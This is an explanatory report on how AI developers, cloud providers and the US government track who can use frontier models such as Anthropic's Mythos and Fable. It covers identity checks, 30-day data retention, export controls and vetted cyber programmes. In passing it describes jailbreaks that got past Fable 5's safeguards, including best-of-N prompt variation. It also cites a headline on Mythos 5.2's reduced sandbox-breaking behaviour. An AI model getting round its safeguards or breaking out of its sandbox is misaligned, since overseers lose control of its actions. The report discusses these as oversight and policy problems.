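# How AI developers, investors and cloud providers tell government who can use frontier models

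## Who controls access to frontier models and who needs to know

A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models available at a given time. A small number of companies build them, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Most users never have a copy of the model. They use it by remote access, sending requests through an app, a programming interface (API) or a cloud platform to machines that the developer or a cloud company controls. Remote access lets the developer decide who may use the model, and it leaves the records of use with private companies. A government that wants to know who the users are has to find out from those companies, from their business partners or through its own investigations.

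Control of access to frontier models became a practical problem in the United States in 2026. Anthropic had built a model so good at finding flaws in software that the company gave access only to selected organisations. On June 12 the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using two of that model's successors, after a dispute over which organisations Anthropic had given access to and a security warning from Amazon. Anthropic shut down both models for everyone, and the restrictions lasted 18 days.

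### Mythos, Fable and Project Glasswing

Three Anthropic models figure in these events, and news reports often run them together.

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model, on April 7. In the preceding weeks, the company had used it to find thousands of security flaws that the software's makers did not know about. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for being hard to attack. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company had no plans to offer the model to the general public. Instead, it set up Project Glasswing, a programme in which selected organisations use the model to find and repair flaws in their own products and in open-source software. Anthropic named 11 outside launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and gave access to more than 40 other organisations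 without naming them. On June 2 it added about 150 more, in over 15 countries and in industries such as power, water and healthcare. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), each new organisation had to meet security requirements first.

Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 followed on June 9. They share one underlying model and differ in their safeguards. In Fable 5, the version for general use, separate AI systems called classifiers check for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts at distillation, which means training one model on another's answers to copy its abilities. When a classifier flags a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers it. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that this happens in under 5% of sessions. Anthropic lifted the cybersecurity safeguards in Mythos 5 and at first offered it only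 to organisations that already had Mythos Preview.

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are less separate than The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* made them sound when it described Fable 5 as a consumer layer built on top of Mythos 5. A jailbreak gets a model to give help that its safeguards are meant to refuse, and one that got past every safeguard in Fable 5 would give the user the abilities of Mythos 5. A jailbreak could therefore turn a product on general sale into a national security matter. Most jailbreaks expose far less, and Anthropic maintained that the one behind the June order exposed no abilities specific to the Mythos class.

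The June order did not cover Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the shutdown applied only to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. IBTimes UK's *Reporters Debunk Anthropic Mythos NSA Breach Claims* reported that some American Glasswing partners kept their access to the preview, though it is less careful about the differences between the models. Anthropic has continued to release Fable and Mythos together, with version 5.1 of both on September 1 and version 5.2 in November. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported the September release, in which Mythos was again limited to vetted partners.

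### Forms of access

Whoever holds a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, has the most freedom to use it. They can run the model without its developer, remove the safeguards and leave no trace in the developer's records. Controlling the weights mainly means preventing theft, and a customer list is of little use for tracking who has the model once a copy gets out.

Fable 5 offers remote access with safeguards. In June, Anthropic objected that the government was recalling a model deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Nobody reviews that many users individually, so government can realistically ask only for information about patterns of misuse and some assurance that the developer can identify an account holder when necessary.

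Far fewer users get remote access with some safeguards lifted, and the developer picks them. The resulting access list, which names the organisations that may use a restricted model, is short enough for officials to read. But an official with a list of "Mythos users" would still have to ask which safeguards were off for each organisation. At the June launch Anthropic planned a separate programme for biology researchers, who would get the model without its biology and chemistry safeguards but with its cybersecurity safeguards still in place. In October it divided its Cyber Verification Program, through which security teams apply for fuller access, into three tiers.

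Some organisations also use a restricted model inside another product. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), customers on Anthropic's enterprise plan can run Mythos 5.2 through Claude Security, a tool that scans code for flaws, even if they have never joined the verification programme. Their access is narrower than direct access because they can use the model only for the tool's task, but more organisations use the model than have joined the programme.

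A developer's own employees also work with its models before release, often without the public safeguards. Anthropic's protein designers, for example, had already used Mythos 5 for drug design by the day it launched. US export law treats releasing controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States as an export to that person's country, called a "deemed export", so the June 12 order covered Anthropic's foreign staff. Two weeks later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick exempted them for Mythos 5 in a letter quoted in Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026).

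### What each party can see

Developers can see accounts and payments, as well as requests and answers for as long as they keep them. Since June 9, Anthropic has required all traffic on Mythos-class models to be retained for 30 days, including traffic that arrives through other companies' platforms. Developers know much less about the person using the account. When Anthropic was ordered to exclude foreign nationals, it cut off every user because, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time.

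A cloud provider supplies the computing power and often resells the model. Glasswing partners could reach Mythos Preview through Anthropic's own API or through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. The division of labour between developer and cloud provider varies even within one cloud. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* distinguishes an "Anthropic managed" from a "Google managed" service on Google Cloud, and lists an "Anthropic hosted" service at Microsoft. Where the cloud provider has the contract with the customer, it probably has the better record of who the customer is, while the developer knows more about what the model was asked to do, so either company's records alone may be incomplete.

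Investing in a developer gives a company information about the developer's finances and plans, but no particular reason to see user records. Amazon and Google, however, both invest in Anthropic and sell its models. Amazon's cloud business was also a Glasswing launch partner, and Amazon researchers found the method of bypassing Fable 5's safeguards that came to the government's attention in June. They found it by prompting the model, which doesn't require owning shares or running a data centre. Amazon probably differed from other customers more in its standing with senior officials than in any privileged view of the system.

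The customer knows which of its employees and contractors use the model, while the developer may see only activity on a corporate account. Lutnick's June letter reflected this division by exempting listed organisations "and their foreign national employees" from the licence requirement. The government approved each organisation, which was then responsible for its own people. For companies without such an exemption, the order raised questions about their own workforce. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised both developers and customers to consider whether they needed internal controls on the nationality of AI users.

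Several parts of the US government share responsibility for access. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, issued the June 12 order, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Another Commerce body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tests models with their developers, and it examined Fable 5's safeguards before and after Anthropic strengthened them. The National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence and protects classified networks, decides which models count as "covered frontier models" for voluntary review under Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2. Under the same order, the Treasury leads a clearinghouse for software flaws. White House officials have also intervened directly. In April they opposed Anthropic's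 plan to give about 70 more organisations access to Mythos, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Opposes Anthropic's Plan to Expand Access to Mythos Model*.

Several of these bodies also use the models, or want to. Axios' *NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) reports, citing one source, that the NSA was already working with Mythos Preview in April, while the Pentagon was in open dispute with Anthropic. Axios' *Bessent and Wiles met Anthropic's Amodei in sign of thaw* (2026) reports that the Treasury had expressed interest in joining the list. This gives officials a second interest in who else gets access. According to the Hindustan Times, the White House objected in April partly on the grounds that Anthropic might lack the computing power to serve so many newcomers without slowing the government's own use.

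No single office is responsible for receiving user lists. The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* provides for developers to choose early users in collaboration with "the Federal Government" but doesn't specify which part. Anthropic said its contacts that spring included the Office of the National Cyber Director, the Office of Science and Technology Policy, the Treasury, Commerce and the national security agencies.

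### Users, capabilities and incidents

Government may want to know who has access to a model, what the model can do, or what has gone wrong with it, and each kind of information comes from a different source. Officials learn what a model can do by testing it. In June, Senator Mark Warner said the NSA's chief had told him that a Mythos model "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours during an authorised exercise, though IBTimes UK noted that the agency itself had made no statement. Officials learn about incidents only if somebody notices and reports them, as when Anthropic disclosed in April that it was investigating possible unauthorised use of Mythos Preview.

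The government could know a lot about a model without knowing who was using it. Before Fable 5 launched in June, Anthropic, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private testers worked on its safeguards for thousands of hours in total. In the same period, the administration was learning that about 50 organisations had access in addition to those it had approved, according to White House officials' account in the Washington Post, relayed by Kyunghyang Shinmun's *미국, 앤트로픽 '미토스' 수출 통제…'중국 연계 의혹' 한국 통신사 때문*.

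The first reason to know who is using a model is the risk of cyberattack. A model that finds unknown software flaws for a bank's security team will also find them for a thief, and the text of a request often does not show which of them sent it. The second reason is distillation, in which someone uses a model's answers to a large volume of questions to help train a rival model, which its makers may then release without safeguards. The questions can be ordinary and harmless. Anthropic has reported large-scale attempts of this kind aimed at building competing models in authoritarian countries. Officials also worry that military intelligence services in China, Russia and other countries of concern will use the models, and The Indian Express gave this fear as a reason for the administration's aggressive line on new releases. Safeguards help against all of these, but an intelligence service has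 the resources to keep trying to get around them, and it can apply for access through a respectable-looking company.

Companies have reasons not to disclose who uses their models. Customers expect confidentiality, and a published list of organisations scanning their systems for flaws could interest attackers. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) reported that Anthropic declined to name the organisations it added in June. The company wrote that even its 30-day retention rule carried "real costs" with customers. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes a system the company has since announced, which would run safety monitoring on data stored in the customer's own infrastructure. This would ease confidentiality concerns but would presumably leave Anthropic with less to show an investigator.

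Trade secrets are a further concern. Developers that join the voluntary review may face probing questions about a model's design and training data, and the files that agencies collect may attract hackers, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) pointed out. The executive order calls for confidentiality and intellectual-property protections covering the government's access to models, but it has no equivalent clause for customer names.

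A confidentiality clause does less to address the fear of intervention. An agency that receives a list of proposed users can object to it, as the White House did in April. In June, OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of partners whose details it had shared with the authorities. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote at the time: "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers." A company that expects to lose customers if it discloses them will be tempted to disclose late, and doing so gives officials reason to distrust it.

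According to the White House officials, that happened in early June, when Anthropic took days to identify the additional organisations and one was a South Korean telecommunications company with suspected links to China. James (2026), in *SK Telecom named as the Korean carrier*, identified the company as SK Telecom, the country's largest wireless carrier.

### Chronology

| Date (2026) | Event | Source |
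|---|---|---|
| April 7 | Anthropic announces Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing. | Anthropic |
| April 17 | Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, meets White House chief of staff Susie Wiles and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. | Axios |
| Late April | Anthropic discloses an investigation into possible unauthorised access to Mythos Preview. | Hindustan Times |
| Late April | News emerges that the White House opposes access for about 70 more organisations. | Hindustan Times |
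| June 2 | President Trump signs Executive Order 14409. | The White House |
| June 2 | Anthropic extends Project Glasswing to about 150 more organisations. | Anthropic |
| June 5 | President Trump issues a memorandum on wider use of frontier models by national security agencies. | Congressional Research Service |
| June 9 | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to Glasswing partners. | Anthropic |
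| Days before June 12 | SK Telecom loses its access to Mythos. | James |
| June 12 | Anthropic receives the export-control order at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time and disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all users. | Anthropic |
| June 26 | Commerce allows more than 100 US institutions to use Mythos 5. | Semafor |
| June 26 | OpenAI limits GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request. | The Indian Express |
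| June 30 | Commerce lifts the licence requirement for both models. | Cyber Security News |
| July 1 | Fable 5 returns worldwide; Mythos 5 is back for a set of US organisations, with talks continuing on other partners. | Anthropic |
| August 1 | Deadline under Executive Order 14409 for the classified threshold and the voluntary review framework. | Congressional Research Service |
| September 1 | Anthropic releases Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. | Axios |
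| October 6 | Anthropic opens its three-tier Cyber Verification Program and moves Glasswing members into it. | Anthropic |
| By November 10 | Anthropic releases Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. | Help Net Security |

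## How developers and cloud platforms check who is using a model

Banks must run know-your-customer (KYC) checks to establish who a customer is before opening an account. AI developers have adopted this practice for only some of their customers. Most people can start using Claude or ChatGPT without showing identification. The developers ask for documents when a customer wants riskier capabilities or when an account needs further review.

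Helton's *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* compares Anthropic's cybersecurity checks with the three parts of a bank's customer checks: confirming identity, learning what is normal activity for a customer, and examining high-risk customers more closely. The steps match, but the law requires banks to take them, whereas developers have mostly written their own rules and can change them at short notice.

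### From sign-up to suspension

An ordinary account starts with an email address and, on paid plans, a payment method. A bank card suggests a country but doesn't show who types the prompts. An IP address gives a rough location, which a customer can disguise with a virtual private network. Customers also agree to terms of service, and Anthropic's terms prohibit use from certain regions, including China.

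Companies ask for stronger evidence of identity later, if at all. Anthropic's identity checks began to attract attention in April 2026, when TechRadar reported that some users were worried about what would happen to their data. Anthropic may ask users to verify their identity when they try to use certain capabilities, or during what it calls "routine platform integrity checks". According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, an individual needs a physical passport, driving licence or national identity card, and may have to take a live selfie. Someone verifying an organisation also supplies its legal name, address and registration number. A contractor, Persona Identities, collects and holds the images. Anthropic can view them on Persona's platform, for example to review an appeal, but doesn't keep copies.

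OpenAI started a year earlier. Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025) described a check that organisations had to pass to use OpenAI's advanced models. OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* describes the current process, which has separate business and identity checks. A product may require either or both. OpenAI may compare a company's details with official registration or tax records and screen it for risk. Each person can verify only one account or organisation, which makes it harder to run several accounts on one passport. A customer who fails keeps any access it already had, so the check restricts access to particular products but doesn't remove unidentified people from the service.

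Once an account is open, the developer relies mainly on monitoring how the customer uses it. Automated systems flag suspicious requests, and a person may then review them. Anthropic can ban an account for repeated policy violations, among other reasons, and the user can appeal. A banned user whose identity Anthropic never checked can presumably return with a new email address and payment card.

### Why Anthropic keeps prompts for 30 days

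Some misuse looks harmless when each request is viewed alone. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping one gets past the safeguards. Espionage and extortion campaigns may also become visible only across many requests. The 30-day rule for Fable and Mythos lets automated systems analyse those requests together. The rule was also part of Anthropic's case for releasing Fable 5. The company expected some jailbreaks to succeed and wrote that it would rely on monitoring to detect and shut down attacks quickly.

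The rule changed little for consumers, because Anthropic already kept their conversations. It mattered to businesses with "zero data retention" agreements, under which the provider doesn't store their prompts and answers. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* pointed out that the rule overrode those agreements.

By default, Anthropic's staff cannot read the stored conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can open them through a controlled process, for example after an automated flag, and a tamper-proof log records each time they do. The company deletes the data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires it to be kept, so the data may be gone by the time an investigator asks for it.

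Retained records show what an account did better than they show who did it. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports that some attempted misuse involved stolen or misappropriated business credentials. In such a case, the identity check may have worked correctly, but the name on file is the victim's. The best clue that somebody else is using the account is then a sudden change in its behaviour.

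### Buying through a cloud platform

A direct sale leaves the account record, the results of any identity check and the prompts with Anthropic. Each cloud platform divides them differently.

Amazon offers two routes to Anthropic's models. The first is Amazon Bedrock, which sells access to models from many developers. Amazon Web Services (AWS) runs those models in accounts that it says the developers cannot enter. Under the current terms in AWS's *Data retention*, AWS keeps Fable prompts and answers for up to 30 days and its staff may review them, but it doesn't share them with Anthropic. If its systems detect a possible violation, AWS may email questions to the address on the account. It can suspend a customer that breaks the rules or doesn't reply, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*. With the second route, Claude Platform on AWS, Anthropic controls the retained data, much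 as it does in a direct sale.

The Bedrock terms have changed since June. At launch, customers who wanted Fable 5 had to let AWS send their prompts and answers to Anthropic, as InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reported. AWS now describes that setting as "legacy" and shares no content under it. Before Fable, an earlier version of AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* let AWS give developers "classifier metrics" (results from its automated screening) without sharing the prompts themselves. A developer could have learned from these metrics that misuse was rising.

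On Google Cloud's managed service, Google sends the invoices and governs data handling, according to Anthropic's *Claude Models on Google Cloud (Google managed)*. But Google Cloud tells customers they must enable sharing of prompts and responses with Anthropic for abuse monitoring if they want to use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's retention page, the same data stays in Google's cloud. Both could be true if Anthropic analyses the data there, but the two descriptions leave unclear whose staff would open a flagged conversation.

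Microsoft's customers use Claude through a service called Foundry. They set data retention separately for each Azure subscription, the unit Microsoft uses to organise a customer's account, and customers with zero retention need a separate subscription for Fable. Anthropic hosts the Foundry service, so it probably sees more there than on Bedrock, but Microsoft still has the Azure account record.

These arrangements determine what each company could tell government. AWS could identify a Bedrock account holder and, for up to 30 days, produce the prompts. Anthropic could explain what a suspicious series of requests was meant to achieve, but on Bedrock it would first have to get the requests from AWS. Anthropic releases identity records only in response to valid legal process. But when the June restrictions ended, it promised to notify officials of significant jailbreaks and misuse patterns and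 to share its threat reports before publication, which it could do without naming customers. AWS's abuse-detection terms mention reports to outside authorities only for child sexual abuse material, though they don't rule out other reports.

### Vetted programmes for cyber defenders

Anthropic and OpenAI get their fullest identity records from security professionals, because both companies relax their safeguards for applicants who can show that their work is legitimate. The safeguards that stop criminals also interrupt people who analyse malware or test their employer's defences.

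The current terms of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* set out three tiers:

| Tier | Who can apply | Main uses | Limit on users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Incident response, malware analysis, checking for flaws | None by default | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Organisations | Authorised attacks on systems to test them | 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
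| Specialized Access | Organisations | Authorised attacks on critical systems, such as power grids and interbank transfers | 25 | None |

Anthropic reviews every application for Specialized Access "in collaboration with the US government", so officials presumably learn who the applicants are before any of them get access. The programme's terms describe no such government role for the other two tiers, which will contain far more organisations.

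Anthropic requires fairly demanding evidence for Red Team Access. A security-testing firm can point to an industry accreditation or a recent public credit for finding a flaw. A company's internal team must document its security programme and show certificates, published research or a redacted test report. Anthropic prefers sources it can check independently, such as a public registry, and warns that a LinkedIn profile usually isn't enough. It asks much less about individual employees. An internal team gives its name, leader and approximate headcount, and the organisation attests that it has carried out background checks.

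Cloud customers have to link their cloud account to an Anthropic account before applying. They enter an AWS account number, a Google project ID or a pair of Azure identifiers, then run a command to prove that they administer the account. This lets Anthropic connect a verified organisation with an account that the cloud provider would otherwise mainly handle. For now, Anthropic admits customers of Amazon's Bedrock only if they have an exemption from data retention. This is because Anthropic normally requires human review of automated flags, which it says Bedrock doesn't support. AWS's terms do provide for review by AWS staff, so Anthropic may mean review in which it takes part itself.

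OpenAI introduced Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026. In April, it announced additional tiers for users willing to authenticate themselves as defenders. The programme is now called Daybreak. Daybreak Blue reduces how often some general models refuse defensive work, while Daybreak Red adds specialised cyber models and, with rare exceptions, admits only organisations. According to OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*, Persona runs a "Know Your Business" check, then OpenAI reviews whether the applicant is suitable. Individuals applying for Blue need identification, a paid plan and a physical security key. A company that gets Daybreak through Bedrock still needs OpenAI's approval.

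Both developers also restrict what approved customers may do for their own clients, because the developer would not know who those clients are. Ordinary Daybreak approval from OpenAI forbids resale and any use by third parties, and OpenAI directs companies with outside customers to a separate partner programme. Anthropic lets a security firm work for clients after a further approval. In the managed-service version, the firm's staff operate the model and clients receive only the finished work.

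### Location, ownership and nationality

A rule that bars foreign adversaries from using a model has to define "adversary" by criteria a company can check, usually the user's location, the user's citizenship and who owns the user's organisation. A company can't tell from a customer's name alone whether the customer may use the model.

Location is the easiest to check, and the check can run automatically on every request. It misses people who disguise their connection and restricted companies' subsidiaries in permitted countries. A person's location can also conflict with their documents. In *Organization Verification Policy*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a user asked whether a Russian passport would bar its holder from verification wherever they lived.

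Anthropic added an ownership test in September 2025 because companies from China and other restricted places were getting around its location rule through subsidiaries incorporated elsewhere, according to its *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025). The company was concerned that Chinese law could compel such businesses to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, wherever they operated. The test bars organisations whose ownership puts them under the control of a restricted jurisdiction, including any that are more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in unsupported regions. Outlook Business' *Anthropic Bars Companies Majority-Owned by Chinese Entities from Buying its AI Services* noted that the rule also applies to customers who use Anthropic's services through cloud providers.

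Ownership is harder to establish than location. A registration number can be used to find a company's entry in a register, but the entry may show only the immediate shareholder, and the ultimate parent company may be several levels above it. An investor can also control a company while owning only 40% of its shares. Anthropic's wording about "control" seems broad enough to cover that case, but someone would have to investigate and make a judgement. The ownership test also does not detect an individual who works for a foreign intelligence service while employed by a company that passes it.

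A nationality test applies to individuals, but citizenship is poor evidence of whom a person works for. The test would exclude a British hospital's security team and admit an American who sells access to criminals. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes the policy analyst Dean Ball complaining that the June order would keep the British and all other non-Americans from using the best US models.

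Nationality is also the attribute developers know least about. When the June 12 order arrived, Anthropic had identity documents for only some of its users, and many of those documents could not have established nationality. For instance, its identity check accepts driving licences, which American states also issue to foreign residents. Business verification covers the organisation and the person who applies on its behalf, but not the employees who will use the model.

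Many requests also don't come directly from a person. Greenberg Traurig listed internal tools, autonomous agents and other software that sends prompts to a model, sometimes on behalf of a foreign employee who never logs in to Claude. A question about citizenship on the login page would miss all of these requests. Anthropic had less direct control over cloud customers' access and had to ask AWS to cut it off.

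Anthropic might have kept a few customers online by asking them to certify that only Americans would use the models. But the order was already in force that Friday evening, and Anthropic would have had to design the procedure, collect the answers and trust them. Gizmodo judged that the identity checks Anthropic was introducing that month were unlikely to bring Fable 5 back. Two weeks later, Commerce's partial exemption avoided the problem of verifying individual users by approving whole organisations.

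### An invented example: a firm in Toronto

Suppose a Toronto engineering firm has 20 employees, who are citizens of Canada, the United States, India and China. It builds an internal assistant on Fable 5.2 and buys access through Amazon Bedrock. Every employee's request reaches AWS under the same company credential. The firm hasn't applied to any vetted programme.

| Information | Anthropic (developer) | AWS (cloud provider) | US government |
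|---|---|---|---|
| The firm's name and billing details | Not from prompts or an identity check; only if AWS passes them on | Yes | Only if it asks or somebody reports them |
| Prompts and answers | No | For up to 30 days | Through legal process, while AWS still has them |
| The firm's ultimate owners | Probably not | Only if it has looked into them | Perhaps, from other sources |
| Which employee sent a request | No | No | No, unless the firm tells it |
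| The employees' nationalities | No | No | Probably not, since they live in Canada |

The firm passes a location test, because Anthropic sells in Canada. It passes the ownership test unless, say, a Chinese company owns 60% of it through a holding company in Singapore. Anthropic and AWS might not notice that kind of ownership. An order like the one in June would exclude the Canadian, Indian and Chinese employees. The American employee isn't a foreign national but would be using the model through a Canadian company's account, so a lawyer would need to work out whether the order excludes them too.

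If one of the firm's employees uses the assistant to look for flaws in another company's software, AWS's systems may flag the requests, AWS staff may read them, and AWS may email the address on the firm's account. The firm can trace the employee only if its own assistant keeps records. Google Cloud recommends that customers turn on 30-day logging so that they can track misuse by their own users. If the firm replies that it has dealt with the matter, the US government may never learn about it.

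On Google Cloud, the firm would also have had to enable sharing of Fable prompts with Anthropic. If the firm applied for Defense Access, Anthropic would learn the firm's legal name, address and registration number, and could see the applicant's identity document on Persona's platform. Even then, nobody outside the firm would have a list of its employees' nationalities.

### Objections to stronger checks

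Privacy critics object to giving technology companies the power to demand identification. In June, some of Anthropic's users feared that a few large companies would act as what Gizmodo called "digital bouncers" for the internet. Anthropic says that it collects only the minimum it needs and uses the documents only to confirm identity and meet safety and legal obligations, never to train models. That answer is reasonable for the current checks but would be harder to defend under a nationality rule. In *The Fable 5 Shutdown*, privacypointers argued that providers might then need passports or citizenship papers, and new rules for storing them and limiting their use. Checks also exclude people who lack an accepted document, and OpenAI says in *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?* that it can't make exceptions.

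Businesses have objected more to data retention. When Bedrock customers had to share prompts with Anthropic, they faced new contracts and compliance reviews, and one healthcare user asked whether Anthropic would sign the agreement that US law requires for handling patient data. Chris Farris, a cloud security researcher quoted by InfoQ, argued that the change destroyed Bedrock's main attraction, its neutrality between customers and developers. He also warned European customers that US legal requests could reach data held by Anthropic. AWS's decision to keep the data to itself answers the objection about neutrality but does much less to address the concern about US legal requests, since AWS is also an American company.

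Stronger checks also cost developers money. Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025), citing the Financial Times, put the effect of the ownership rule on Anthropic's revenue in "the low hundreds of millions of dollars". Checks also delay legitimate defenders, as the queue for Red Team Access shows. The companies respond by matching the check to the risk, so that ordinary programmers need no special approval and only people who want help with attacks have to document their work.

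Anthropic plans to address concerns about data retention by monitoring data held in customers' own infrastructure. It developed the system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, with more than 100 customers, including large banks, and customers will be able to use their own encryption keys. Until the system is generally available, eligible customers have zero retention, which on Bedrock lasts until December 31. The system will send warnings directly to the customer, and Anthropic's staff won't have to review them. That suits a bank with privileged documents that outsiders may not read. But if the person misusing the model works for the bank, the bank's own security team will decide what to do, and Anthropic's staff and the government may not find out who it was.

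## What cloud providers must record and report about foreign customers

No general US rule requires cloud providers to tell the government who their foreign customers are. In January 2024, BIS proposed requiring companies that rent out computing power to identify every foreign customer and report those training large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. BIS never made the proposal final. Export controls on advanced chips do require some companies to tell BIS about customers who rent those chips, but only in much narrower circumstances.

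### The 2024 proposal

The proposal started as a measure against hackers. Foreign attackers rent American servers, use them briefly and move to others before investigators can trace them. Some rent through foreign resellers, which may not record who their customers are. On January 19, 2021, President Trump signed Executive Order 13984, which directed Commerce to propose identity checks on foreign customers. In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 told Commerce to extend the checks to foreign resellers and to require reports when foreign persons trained certain AI models on American infrastructure. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) explains a single draft rule covering both orders.

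The draft applied to "infrastructure as a service" (IaaS), meaning rented processing, storage or networking on which customers can run software of their own choice. Before opening an account for a foreign customer, the provider would have had to collect:

- the customer's name and address, and the places from which it would use the service
- the means and source of payment
- an email address and telephone number
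- the IP addresses used to reach the account, with the date and time of each access
- for an organisation, the names of its "beneficial owners", defined as individuals who own at least 25% of it or exercise substantial control over it.

The 25% threshold is lower than the 50% in Anthropic's ownership test, and it is used to identify individual owners rather than a parent company. The provider would then have had to verify the customer's identity, through documents or other evidence, and keep the records for two years after the account was closed or last used. For American customers, the provider would only have had to establish that the customer and its owners were American.

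Providers would have kept most of this information themselves and made it available to investigators on request. Each year, a provider would have sent Commerce a certification describing how it checked identities, how many customers it had, which foreign resellers it used and how many foreign accounts it had failed to verify, but not naming its customers.

Foreign resellers would have had to run the same checks, and the American provider would have been responsible for making sure they did. If Commerce asked for a reseller's written procedures, the provider would have had ten calendar days to hand them over. If the provider knew that a reseller had failed to correct its shortcomings, it would have had to end the relationship within 30 days. BIS wrote in 2024 that it could not estimate the number of foreign resellers, because only the providers had that information.

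Providers would have had to send names to the government automatically only when a foreign person trained a large model. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* reproduces the draft text, which covered models that could aid or automate cyberattacks, for example by finding software flaws or choosing targets. BIS planned to define the technical conditions later and never settled which models would count. An American company would also have had to report an investment in a foreign AI developer if it invested partly through computing credits and had reason to believe the developer would use them to train such a model.

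### An invented case: from contract to report

Suppose the rule had taken effect and a company in São Paulo wanted to train a model that met the conditions. On March 1 it signs a contract with a Singapore reseller of an American cloud. Training will run from March 5 to March 26.

The reporting duty begins with the contract, because the draft covered any transaction that "could result" in such training. The reseller has 15 calendar days, until March 16, to report to the American provider. The provider must file the report with Commerce within 30 calendar days of the transaction, by March 31, which is five days after the training ends. If the company had bought directly from the American provider, Commerce would have had the report by March 16, about halfway through the run.

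The report identifies the company and its ultimate owner, and includes the same contact, payment and IP details that the provider collects from any foreign customer. It also gives the estimated number of computing operations, the start and completion dates, the type of AI chip and the measures protecting the finished weights. The provider must list any incidents in the past four years in which somebody gained unauthorised access to model weights or source code.

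Under the draft, a provider would have had 15 days to answer further questions from BIS, and 15 days to correct an error in its report after discovering it. The draft did not require anyone to wait for approval before training, so officials who objected to a training run would have needed some other power to stop it.

A transaction could also become reportable after it had begun, if the provider learned more about what the customer was building. BIS gave the example of an American company that agrees to train a modest model for a foreign client, then finds partway through that the model will be more capable than planned. The draft defined "knowledge" to include awareness that something was highly probable, and BIS would infer knowledge if a provider deliberately avoided learning the facts.

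### What became of the proposal

The comment period closed on April 29, 2024, and the Biden administration left office without issuing a final rule. President Trump revoked Order 14110 on January 20, 2025. The revocation removed the presidential instruction behind the training reports and the reseller checks, the parts of the draft most relevant to AI. It did not affect Order 13984, so Commerce still has a basis for requiring identity checks on foreign customers and for the order's "special measures", which would let the Secretary restrict accounts for particular foreign persons or countries linked to cyberattacks.

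The draft is defunct in practice, although the revocation did not formally withdraw it and AGORA, an archive of AI laws and policies, lists it as proposed but not finalised. To revive the identity checks, Commerce would probably have to rewrite the draft without the AI provisions and consult again.

### Objections on cost, privacy and lost business

BIS had asked for views in 2021, before it wrote the draft, and received 21 comments. Most commenters who discussed costs expected them to be substantial. BIS later estimated the total cost at between $270,672 and $171.7 million a year. The range is wide mainly because BIS didn't know how many firms the rule would cover. Its low figure assumed 25 providers, and its high figure added every telecommunications reseller in the country, for 1,837 in all. BIS estimated that checking one new customer would cost about $39, for 20 minutes of a manager's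 time.

Even the high estimate was based on each firm opening at most 1,000 affected accounts a year. That looks low for the four large providers that BIS says dominate the market. BIS's main concession on cost was flexibility. Providers could design checks to suit their size and risks, and those with a good programme against abuse could apply for an exemption from the identity checks, though not from the training reports.

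Commenters worried that the requirements would conflict with European and Californian data protection law. BIS replied that either those laws did not protect the information or an exemption would apply. It did not name an exemption, so its reply would have given little help to a provider facing a European regulator. BIS did more to address the concern by leaving out national identification numbers, which it judged unduly burdensome and unnecessary, and by limiting access to the records to employees who needed them.

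Some commenters expected the special measures to drive foreign customers to providers based outside the United States. BIS responded by requiring the Secretary to consider, before imposing a measure, whether it would put American providers at a significant competitive disadvantage. This dealt with restrictions on whole countries but did little about ordinary foreign customers who might choose a European provider to avoid the paperwork.

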